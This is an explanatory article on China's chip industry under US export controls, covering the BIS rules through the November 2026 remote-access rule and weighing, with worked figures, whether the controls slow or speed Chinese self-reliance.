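# China's domestic chip industry under US export controls

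## The Shenzhen chip expo and the controls behind it

China's domestic chip industry consists of the companies that design and make semiconductors in China and the firms that supply their machines and materials. In 2014 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in every part of chipmaking by 2030. Since October 2022, broad US export controls have required a licence, often refused, to send listed chips, tools, software or services to China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. They mainly target AI accelerators, which are chips built to train or run AI models, and the equipment for making them. The best-known kind of accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), the speciality of the American company Nvidia. The Chinese company Huawei sells a custom design called Ascend.

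According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the US government wants to keep its lead in advanced chips and slow China's progress, particularly in military uses. Beijing has responded by seeking self-reliance, so that China can design and make chips without foreign suppliers that could cut it off. Observers disagree about whether the controls slow that effort or speed it up.

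### The expo

In autumn 2025, hundreds of companies showed their products at the WeSemiBay Semiconductor Ecosystem Expo in Shenzhen. NPR correspondent John Ruwitch attended, and NPR published his report, *In the shadow of U.S. export controls*, on 19 December 2025. It starts at the stand of SiCarrier, a four-year-old, government-backed company that makes chip-manufacturing tools, where visitors were crowding round the machines to take pictures and stream video.

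Zhang Hengming, who chairs an AI electronics alliance, told Ruwitch that friction with the United States was on the whole good for China's chip industry. Zeng Yaoguang's company makes precision pneumatic tools for chip plants and other factories. His products counted as high technology in China 15 years ago and are now common, and he thought chips might become common too in 30 or 50 years. He also thought China might overtake the United States in chips very quickly.

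Jarod Wang, who works for a chip design firm in Shenzhen, said in a speech at the expo that Chinese companies cannot buy the best GPUs for AI data centres or the most advanced chipmaking equipment, that they face restrictions on cloud computing, and that the best AI software suits foreign chips. He said companies would have to find their own technical paths instead of copying. He still saw no major technical barrier, and told Ruwitch that the job "simply requires time and resources".

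Everyone Ruwitch quoted from the expo floor works in the industry or promotes it. Their confidence is good evidence that the controls have become a rallying cry, but weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce. Ruwitch was more cautious, concluding that China can design and prototype relatively advanced chips but has not mastered mass production. A prototype needs only a handful of working chips, while a large AI data centre needs tens of thousands of identical ones, made by a factory whose yield (the share of manufactured chips that work) is high enough to cover the cost of the failures.

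### From design to working accelerator

Wang's obstacles sit at different points on the way from a drawing to a working accelerator, and US law bears on those points unevenly.

The first step in making a chip is design, in which engineers lay out billions of transistors using specialised software, much of it American. In May 2025, BIS told the software's suppliers that they needed licences to sell it to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms. Many Chinese companies can therefore design an advanced chip, but have trouble finding somebody to manufacture it.

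Nvidia and most other chip designers own no factories. They hire a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, to manufacture their chips. A foundry builds circuits on a silicon wafer in layers. One machine deposits a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with ultraviolet light, and another machine etches material away along the pattern. The cycle repeats many times before the foundry cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies. SiCarrier's range includes machines that deposit the films.

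The process node, a generation of manufacturing technology that the industry labels in nanometres, depends largely on how fine the pattern is; a smaller label means denser and more efficient chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older method. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints finer patterns, and nobody has sold an EUV machine to China. A factory with only DUV machines can still reach finer nodes by exposing one layer several times with different patterns, but each extra pass takes time and risks misaligning the patterns, which lowers the yield. BIS restricts EUV machines, advanced DUV machines and the multiple-exposure technique. Most of the world's lithography machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington has also pressed those two governments to impose their own restrictions, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

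The controls have reduced the trade in chipmaking equipment without ending it. The Congressional Research Service puts US sales of this equipment to China at $6.8 billion in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2024, not counting sales through third countries.

A processor die also needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), explains that Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same processor die, made by TSMC with its 4-nanometre technology. The H100 has five HBM stacks, while the H200 has six of a newer type, which deliver data about 40% faster. The two chips are equally fast at arithmetic, so they differ little for training, which builds an AI model from data. The H200 is clearly better for inference,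 which runs the finished model for users, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory during inference.

Packaging then joins the die and the memory stacks into a single unit. BIS has restricted sales of HBM and advanced packaging equipment to all of China since December 2024.

The last requirement is software that lets programmers use the chip. The obstacle Wang described comes more from habit than from law. AI developers have spent years writing code for Nvidia's hardware, so a Chinese accelerator needs its own tools or a way to run existing code. The Congressional Research Service lists open-source technology among the things China can still access under the controls.

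Analysts disagree about which of these steps gives Washington the most leverage. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from an advocacy group that favours tight controls, ranks making processor dies first and argues that the United States has little direct hold over China's progress in memory and packaging. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service regard HBM as a key chokepoint. The two sides may partly be considering different kinds of leverage, since the United States can stop foreign companies from selling HBM to China but has a much harder time stopping a Chinese company from learning to make it.

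### The controls from 2019 to 2026

The US controls first targeted individual companies. In May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant that firms needed a licence to supply it with US goods and technology. Huawei could still send its designs to foreign foundries, so in 2020 BIS extended its authority to any firm in the world that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Listed companies could still obtain some US goods and technology. BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, and its guidance let SMIC obtain technology for 14-nanometre and older chips without a licence.

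In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to export advanced accelerators, and the equipment to make them, to any buyer in China. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips that put them just below the limits. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, used the H800 for its language model.

A year later BIS closed that gap. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, judged chips mainly by a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The calculation is simple. A chip does arithmetic on numbers stored in a certain count of bits, and it gets faster as the numbers get shorter. TPP multiplies the bits per number by the trillions of operations the chip performs each second at that length:

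TPP = bits per number × trillions of operations per second

By IFP's figures, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8 × 1,979 = 15,832. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the earlier threshold was 4,800. CSET says officials probably lowered it to 1,600 for chips with a high performance density, meaning a lot of processing for their size, because they worried that Chinese companies would link large numbers of weaker chips. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia redesigned again and produced the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. That is 15% of the H100's score, but the H20 remained useful for inference because it kept fast memory.

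In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added the restrictions on HBM, packaging equipment and more chipmaking tools. BIS put another 140 organisations on the Entity List in the same package.

In April 2025 the second Trump administration required Nvidia to obtain a licence for the H20. It reversed course in July, and by August it had approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to selected Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25%. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip.

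BIS (2026) wrote the H200 decision into its regulations on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse applications to sell to Chinese buyers, but it would now judge each application on its merits for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 (15,832) and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at 36,000 by IFP's figures. The rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples of the chips, and it limits total shipments to China to half of what the maker ships to US customers, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

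In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into three tiers and capped the computing power that most of them could import. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text on the books, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) points out, and exporters could not be sure which older provisions still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement follows a company headquartered in China wherever it operates, so a Malaysian subsidiary, for instance, cannot buy accelerators freely (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

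That still left a Chinese company free to rent somebody else's accelerators. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So when Wang complained of cloud restrictions in autumn 2025, the general law was looser than his list implied, and it did not become as strict until a year later.

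### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a new interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. An interim final rule is binding while the agency collects comments, and the agency may change it in response. The comment period runs to 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation.

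ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, links the timing of the administration's move to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed.

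The rule itself, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has three main parts. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give certain companies remote access to a "significant" amount of computing power. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran. BIS will consider applications case by case. An operator that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence before it starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese customer.

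"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing by the H100's score gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

or roughly 760 H100s. The per-chip figure holds up against an independent conversion. The AI Diffusion Rule set national quotas of 790,000,000 TPP, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates one quota with about 50,000 high-end GPUs, which works out at 15,800 each. Analysts often add up unlike chips in this way, in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. Nvidia's GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, by IFP's figures, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, so 200 of them use up the allowance.

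This is a small cluster by the standards of AI companies. In June 2025 the American company xAI had 200,000 H100s and H200s at its Colossus site, more than 260 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled models themselves if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Working on 8-bit numbers at full theoretical speed, which no real cluster sustains, 758 H100s would need about two years to carry out that many operations. A Chinese company within the limit could run a modest service or do research, but it could not train a model of that size on a useful schedule.

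Splitting a large order between buildings that work together does not get round the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the fullest of the law-firm accounts, explains that the total covers "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance workloads as a single whole. Sites without such links appear to count separately, and the firm advises operators to check whether their own sites would.

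The licence requirement has one sizeable exemption, for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. The limits of this exemption could be hard to enforce, since the same accelerators can rank videos one week and train a language model the next. An operator relying on it therefore has to know what its tenant is doing.

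Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says the rule includes contestable claims by BIS about whether some of those earlier arrangements were lawful, and operators may well dispute them.

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced accelerators to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be passed on to someone else. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so American cloud providers can keep building there. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with penalties ranging from import restrictions to a lower standing under US export rules. These measures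 matter indirectly to Chinese companies, because data centres in Malaysia, including ones that Megaspeed uses, have supplied them with computing power they could not import.

**Foundries and chip designers.** The third part concerns chips that do not exist yet. Huawei had earlier used other design firms as intermediaries to get Ascend chips made at TSMC, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2025, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency put more of the burden of checking on foundries and on the packaging companies that finish their chips. Lee Hyung-doo (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, an article for the South Korean trade paper Electronic Times, explains how the system works. If a foundry makes a processor at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, US law presumes that it is an advanced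 AI chip and needs an export licence. The manufacturer could overcome that presumption in three ways:

- The designer had US approval or authorisation.
- The foundry itself verified that the finished chip had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.
- A packaging company on a US-approved list verified the same thing.

The transistor count was the practical route for small designers without approval. Lee reports that six of the world's 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, including Samsung. The new rule closes the second and third routes to any designer that is based, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, certain other countries of concern, or the five newly added countries. US officials want to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, splitting an accelerator into pieces that each stay below the transistor limit,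 and ordering the pieces from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan.

Only the approved-designer route remains for them, and its rules are still changing. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved designers' application deadline to 31 December 2026. A Chinese designer that cannot get approval must either have its new processor made with technology older than 16 nanometres or join the queue at a foundry inside China.

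## Three views of what the controls do

When the controls drive a Chinese chip designer from TSMC to SMIC, SMIC gains a customer it might never have won on merit, and the designer has to use an older process node. Analysts have argued for years about which effect is larger and how long each will last.

There are three main views of the export controls. The acceleration view is that they speed up Chinese self-reliance by giving domestic suppliers customers they used to lack. The constraint view is that the controls hold China back, and that Beijing would have sought self-reliance with or without them. The dependence view is that the United States should sell China good chips but not its best ones, so that Chinese companies keep relying on American hardware. These views overlap. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group paper by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on 2 December 2026, describes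 Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang as arguing both that tighter controls would accelerate self-reliance and that sales could keep China dependent.

### The acceleration view

For decades China's government pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, with poor results. Foreign chips were generally better, and the companies had products of their own to sell. A programme that Beijing launched in 2014 and 2015 aimed for domestic producers to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025. They supplied about 30%, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that has published work on several sides of this dispute.)

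Chinese toolmakers had an even harder time. A chipmaking machine improves mostly by running in a real factory, where engineers find its faults and the maker fixes them in the next version. But a factory manager who tries out an unproven machine risks spoiled wafers, and gains little if a reliable American or Japanese one is for sale. Because their machines were worse, Chinese toolmakers had few customers, which was part of the reason the machines didn't catch up.

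People who hold the acceleration view think the controls broke that circle. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The controls take some foreign products off the Chinese market, so Chinese suppliers of those products lose their strongest competitors.
2. Washington keeps extending the controls, so Chinese companies also worry about products that are still on sale. They line up Chinese suppliers as insurance, even for ordinary chips that no US rule covers.
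3. A buyer who expects to need a Chinese product later will put up with its faults now. The supplier gets revenue and, more importantly, experience.
4. Self-reliance therefore becomes a commercial need for the buyers, who pursue it without officials having to force them.

The strongest evidence for this argument comes from the equipment market. By CSIS's figures, Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, despite state support since 2014. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, past the official target of 30%. Their share of the market for etching and film-deposition machines is 40%. Shivakumar and his co-authors add that the gains probably come from machines for older process nodes. The Chinese toolmaker Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production.

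The timing fits the acceleration view, since state support began before the controls and most of the customers came after them. But Beijing was also spending more and tightening its buying mandates during those years, so the rise in market share alone doesn't show how much of it the controls caused.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, makes a stronger version of the case in *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026). He thinks the claim that China "has always aggressively pursued self-reliance" in semiconductors is simply wrong. Global supply chains and the complexity of the tools set this industry apart from others, and Chinese factories had to compete at the cutting edge. Without the controls, they would have remained reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools, and to some extent they still are. He says the controls, particularly those of October 2022, added "rocket fuel" to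 the toolmakers' attempts to get into leading factories. One industry insider told him that the switch to domestic tools was the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". He expects that by 2028 every new chip factory in China will probably be able to run with half its tools domestically made, even without government support.

Triolo concludes that the American strategy of squeezing choke points has failed, in the sense that China has been able to respond forcefully. He does not claim that China has caught up. He describes SMIC as pushing Dutch DUV machines beyond their intended capabilities to make Huawei's chips, often with low and inconsistent yields. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is aiming for roughly 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Triolo believes that is attainable in some areas but not all, and that full independence from US technology is still quite distant.

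Some coverage has gone further and claimed that the controls helped China. In September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* reported on a Morgan Stanley analysis, citing the South China Morning Post. The bank looked at 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. Companies working on technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers made up about one in five new listings in 2026, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely aligned with the chip supply chain. The share of companies contributing more broadly to supply-chain self-sufficiency rose from 41% to around 60%.

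Stock listings show that investors will fund replacements for foreign technology, but not whether the replacements work or how many the companies can make. They therefore cannot support TechRadar's inference that China might no longer need American hardware even if the restrictions ended overnight. The mix of listings may also partly reflect official priorities. Triolo reports that the office of Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees chip policy, has explored with the securities regulator how capital markets could better support the industry.

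Many critics also object that the controls cost American companies money. After the April 2025 restriction on the H20, which Nvidia reported had cost it $5.5 billion, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025) argued that the US market alone is too small to fund the next generation of products. In a 2024 review of older evidence, the think tank CEPA cited a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that estimated that American suppliers had lost $130 billion in market value.

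On the other side, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patent filings and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. It found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. These findings are compatible because a fall in market value reflects profits that investors expect a company to lose, while the damage ITIF worries about would appear in research budgets. The AI boom has probably limited the harm too, since Nvidia can sell most of its chips outside China.

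Holders of the acceleration view generally concede that the controls hurt China at first. The CSIS analysis accepts that they slowed the deployment of large AI models and effectively kept Chinese factories from producing chips beyond the 7-nanometre node. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) says controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends pairing targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, similarly concedes that the controls gained time but says they also fostered a separate Chinese ecosystem. The acceleration view therefore depends heavily on its holders' expectation that the new Chinese suppliers will outlast the delay.

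### The constraint view

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), makes one of the fullest arguments that the controls are working. David Sacks of CFR (not the Trump technology adviser of the same name) and Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, also think Beijing would pursue self-reliance whatever Washington did.

Defenders of the controls have strong historical evidence to start from. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that reducing dependence on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment was official Chinese policy before April 2018, when the first Trump administration opened the current era of chip controls by restricting sales of US-designed chips to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. If China's goal came before the controls, dropping them would give it better chipmaking equipment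 without changing that goal.

Triolo's objection does not fully answer this point because it concerns officials, who clearly wanted self-reliance before 2018. Factory managers often did not, and a government plan does not improve a bad etching machine. To answer Triolo, a defender of the controls has to argue either that Beijing would eventually have overcome the managers' reluctance or that their new enthusiasm is worth less than the machines they have lost.

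McGuire takes the second route. He argues that equipment controls have held SMIC at the 7-nanometre node, which Nvidia last used for an AI accelerator in the A100, released in 2020. Huawei published a three-year roadmap in September 2025, and according to McGuire the chips it planned for 2026 had a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the Ascend 910C it was already selling. He suggests that Huawei may be struggling to produce advanced chips at home, though the roadmap shows only what Huawei planned to make. He adds that most or even all of its earlier Ascend 910B and 910C chips may have used dies that TSMC made illicitly.

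The constraint view is also about relative progress. The computing power needed to train a leading AI model has grown an average of 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire, so a country that stands still quickly falls behind. He calculated that the best American chips had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best in late 2025 and would have 17 times as much by the second half of 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, puts the current lead at five to eight times. He notes that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which had been on sale for three months, still lagged the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. McGuire also estimates that Huawei's total output is a small and shrinking percentage of Nvidia's.

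Reports of rapid Chinese growth do not refute him, because China's output can grow quickly and still shrink relative to Nvidia's. For example, if Huawei doubles its output of computing power in a year and Nvidia triples its own, Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's falls by a third.

All this matters only if computing power is what limits Chinese AI. McGuire thinks it is, because in his judgment China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) also calls computing power China's binding constraint. It says the controls were meant to "slow, shrink, and degrade" Chinese progress at the frontier, not to eliminate it.

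That is a fair reply to critics who treat every good Chinese model as proof that the controls have failed. Tech Policy Press, for instance, counts continued improvement in Chinese models as evidence that the strategy is backfiring. But FDD's standard is very easy to meet, since any Chinese company short of chips seems to qualify. A useful test has to compare China under the controls with China without them, including what its industry would have learned in each case.

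### The dependence view

The idea of deliberately selling advanced chips to China became respectable in Washington quite suddenly. When the Trump administration asked for public comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to the political economy publication Phenomenal World (2025). The administration approved H20 sales that summer, and security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling the change "a strategic misstep". In December Trump went further and approved sales of the H200.

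McGuire, who opposed the H200 decision, attributes it partly to concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor to Nvidia. The argument for selling is that Chinese AI engineers know Nvidia's software and would rather keep using it. If they can buy Nvidia's chips legally, they will buy fewer from Huawei, leaving it with less money for research and fewer demanding customers to find faults in its software. Nvidia can put its Chinese revenue into its next generation of chips. American AI companies keep their lead because they have better chips than those sold in China, and Chinese companies keep building their products around a supply that Washington could cut off. Rhodium Group describes this as a bet that China's dependency "will translate into strategic leverage".

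For the bet to work, the chip sold to China has to be better than anything buyers can get at home but worse than what American companies use. The H200 met both conditions when Trump approved it. By McGuire's reading of Huawei's roadmap, the company would not have a better chip until the end of 2027. Trump had declined to allow sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design made for China.

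The distinction between good chips and the best ones is less clear than it looks, though. McGuire notes that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the rejected B30A, and that US rules ban exporters from shipping the type of high-bandwidth memory the H200 uses to China as a separate product. The range of suitable chips also changes, because each time Huawei improves its chips, the United States has to offer something better or lose customers.

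This argument extends the acceleration view by reasoning that if a closed market helps Huawei, an open one should hurt it. But the first claim could be true and the second false, because the controls may have taught Chinese buyers a lasting lesson about the risk of relying on American suppliers. A buyer who experienced the H20 reversals of 2025 has good reason to keep a Chinese supplier, whatever Nvidia is offering this year. Tech Policy Press reports that Chinese industry associations and government agencies have often opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington has eased its rules, because they think ending the reliance is worth the drawbacks.

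Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some policymakers in Washington felt misled by claims that selling chips to China would hold back its domestic industry (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, 2026). She said Chinese companies had obtained leading technology and copied it.

The leverage is also limited, because Washington can stop the next shipment of chips, but those already delivered will keep running in Chinese data centres for years. With rented computing power, the owner can switch off a customer's access. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios for future policy, Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. This is probably a better design than selling chips if leverage is the main aim, although Beijing can also see the leverage it would give Washington.

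### Effort, output and total computing power

Much of the argument between these camps comes from treating three claims as one:

- The controls raised Chinese effort, meaning spending on research, new companies and buyers' willingness to try domestic products.
- They raised Chinese output, meaning the number and quality of the chips and machines that Chinese factories make.
- They leave China with more total computing power than open sales would have, counting imported and rented chips as well as domestic ones.

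Each claim needs its own evidence, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The claim about effort has the best support. In a discussion paper for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Liu, Liu and colleagues studied an earlier American rule, from 2007, that restricted exports to China of civilian products with military applications. They compared products the rule covered with products it only just left out. If the two groups were otherwise similar, later differences between the firms that used them are probably effects of the rule. The affected firms imported less of the controlled products, raised research spending by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patents. Their patenting rose in both related and unrelated fields. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled.

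This is the strongest causal evidence for any part of the acceleration view, because the comparison relies on more than timing. But it concerns a narrower rule in a different period, and a patent does not guarantee a working product, let alone mass production.

The evidence on output is more mixed, and market shares are often misread. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to reach 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. Chinese production has grown, but the domestic share also rises when imports fall. If a country buys 100 chips, 20 of them domestic, and then loses 60 of its 80 imports, the domestic share goes from 20% to 50% even if domestic production stays the same.

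The same caution applies to evidence on the other side. CSIS's localisation paper cites a 9.8% fall in Chinese chip production in 2022 following the controls. The October 2022 package was in force for less than three months of that year, so it can hardly explain most of the fall.

**Total computing power.** This is the measure that matters most to defenders of the controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a paired strategy, in which the United States squeezes China's supply of computing power while expanding its own, so as to widen the absolute gap. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities.) China's total has three main parts:

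total = domestic chips + imported chips + rented chips

The controls may raise the first part, but they lower the second and, since November 2026, probably the third. China is better off on this measure only if the extra domestic chips outweigh the foreign chips it has lost.

McGuire's numbers give a rough sense of the hurdle. He considered a case in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so for arithmetic these are about three million H100-equivalents. DeepSeek's researchers found that an Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. To replace the H200s, China would therefore need

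3,000,000 ÷ 0.6 = 5,000,000

extra Ascend 910Cs, on top of whatever it would have made under open sales. Even McGuire's most generous assumption for Huawei's entire production in 2026 was two million chips. The controls could have doubled or tripled Huawei's output and still left China with far less computing power that year.

The calculation assumes that Beijing would have allowed the sales. If it would have blocked most of the H200s, the controls kept fewer chips out of China and the hurdle is lower.

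Defenders of the acceleration view can also reply that one year is too short a test, since their argument is about growth. To test this reply with invented numbers, suppose that under open sales China imports 3 units of computing power every year and makes 0.3 units in the first year, with output growing 30% a year. Under the controls it imports nothing but makes 0.6 units in the first year, with output growing 60% a year.

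| Year | New supply, open sales | New supply, controls | Running total, open sales | Running total, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 10.1 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 16.1 | 31.2 | 41.9 |

This example assumes that the controls immediately double domestic output and double its growth rate, which strongly favours the acceleration view. Even so, new supply takes until the fifth year to catch up with what it would have been without the controls, and cumulative supply takes until the eighth. So the claims about effort and output can be true for years while the claim about total computing power is false.

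This result depends heavily on the assumption that imports stay flat. If imports also grew by 60% a year, because Nvidia sold better chips or more of them, new supply under the controls would never reach a fifth of the supply under open sales. In the long run, the controls would therefore leave China with more total computing power than open sales only if Chinese production grew faster than American sales would have, and kept doing so for a long time.

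Rhodium Group's scenarios are more realistic. Goujon and Reynolds compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud providers. In the stricter one, Washington enforces limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the American lead as a multiple of the Chinese total.

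| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with regulated rental | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Stricter enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

For any given rate of Chinese production growth, stricter enforcement leaves China further behind. Supporters of the acceleration view would object that the growth rate itself depends on the policy. In the strongest version of their case, strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly, and easy access to American chips makes it grow slowly. By this estimate, the American lead in 2030 would then be 5x under either policy, but strict enforcement would keep China much further behind until then.

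These are projections, and they stop in 2030, when fast-growing Chinese production might be about to pull ahead. The ratios also depend on how much the United States installs, so they don't directly measure China's total. Still, they make it hard to argue that the controls have already backfired on computing power.

Total computing power is an incomplete measure of the controls' effects. Tech Policy Press says much of China's computing power sits unused, and if so, the total overstates what its AI companies get from it. Beijing might also prefer a smaller supply of chips that nobody can cut off to a larger one that Washington controls. In that case, the controls could be helping China reach its own goal even though they leave it with fewer chips.

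### Where the views part

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, frames the policy debate as a dispute over timelines and predictions. Several of the disagreements are factual, and evidence could in principle resolve them.

*Would Chinese companies have switched to Chinese suppliers without the controls?* Triolo says the leading factories would not have, and Chinese suppliers' low market shares before the controls support him. The constraint view holds only if Beijing's money and mandates would have been enough on their own, at least eventually. It would help to know how companies responded to official pressure when foreign products were still freely available, and whether they now choose Chinese products when they can still buy foreign ones.

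The acceleration argument, that the controls help Chinese firms by protecting their home market, is more convincing for chipmaking tools than for AI chips. If Chinese foundries already sell every advanced chip they can make, a protected market adds no chips this year, and H200 sales would not take any away. Triolo describes SMIC dividing scarce capacity between Huawei and other designers, which suggests that accelerator production is limited by machines rather than orders. Protection can bring toolmakers more orders, because a factory can choose whose etching machine to install. Selling H200s while restricting chipmaking equipment would leave that protected market largely intact.

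*How fast can China expand production without EUV machines?* Rhodium Group estimates that, under strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 would be 17x if Chinese production grows slowly and 5x if it grows quickly. No other uncertainty in its scenarios changes the estimate as much. McGuire expects SMIC's node to remain a limit, while Triolo sees a supply chain improving faster than anyone in the industry thought possible before October 2022.

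The dependence view holds only if Chinese buyers would return to American chips and Beijing would let them. Buyers' stated preferences are weak evidence, because a company may want Nvidia's chips but not be free to order them. Completed purchases, and the conditions officials attached to them, would be far more informative.

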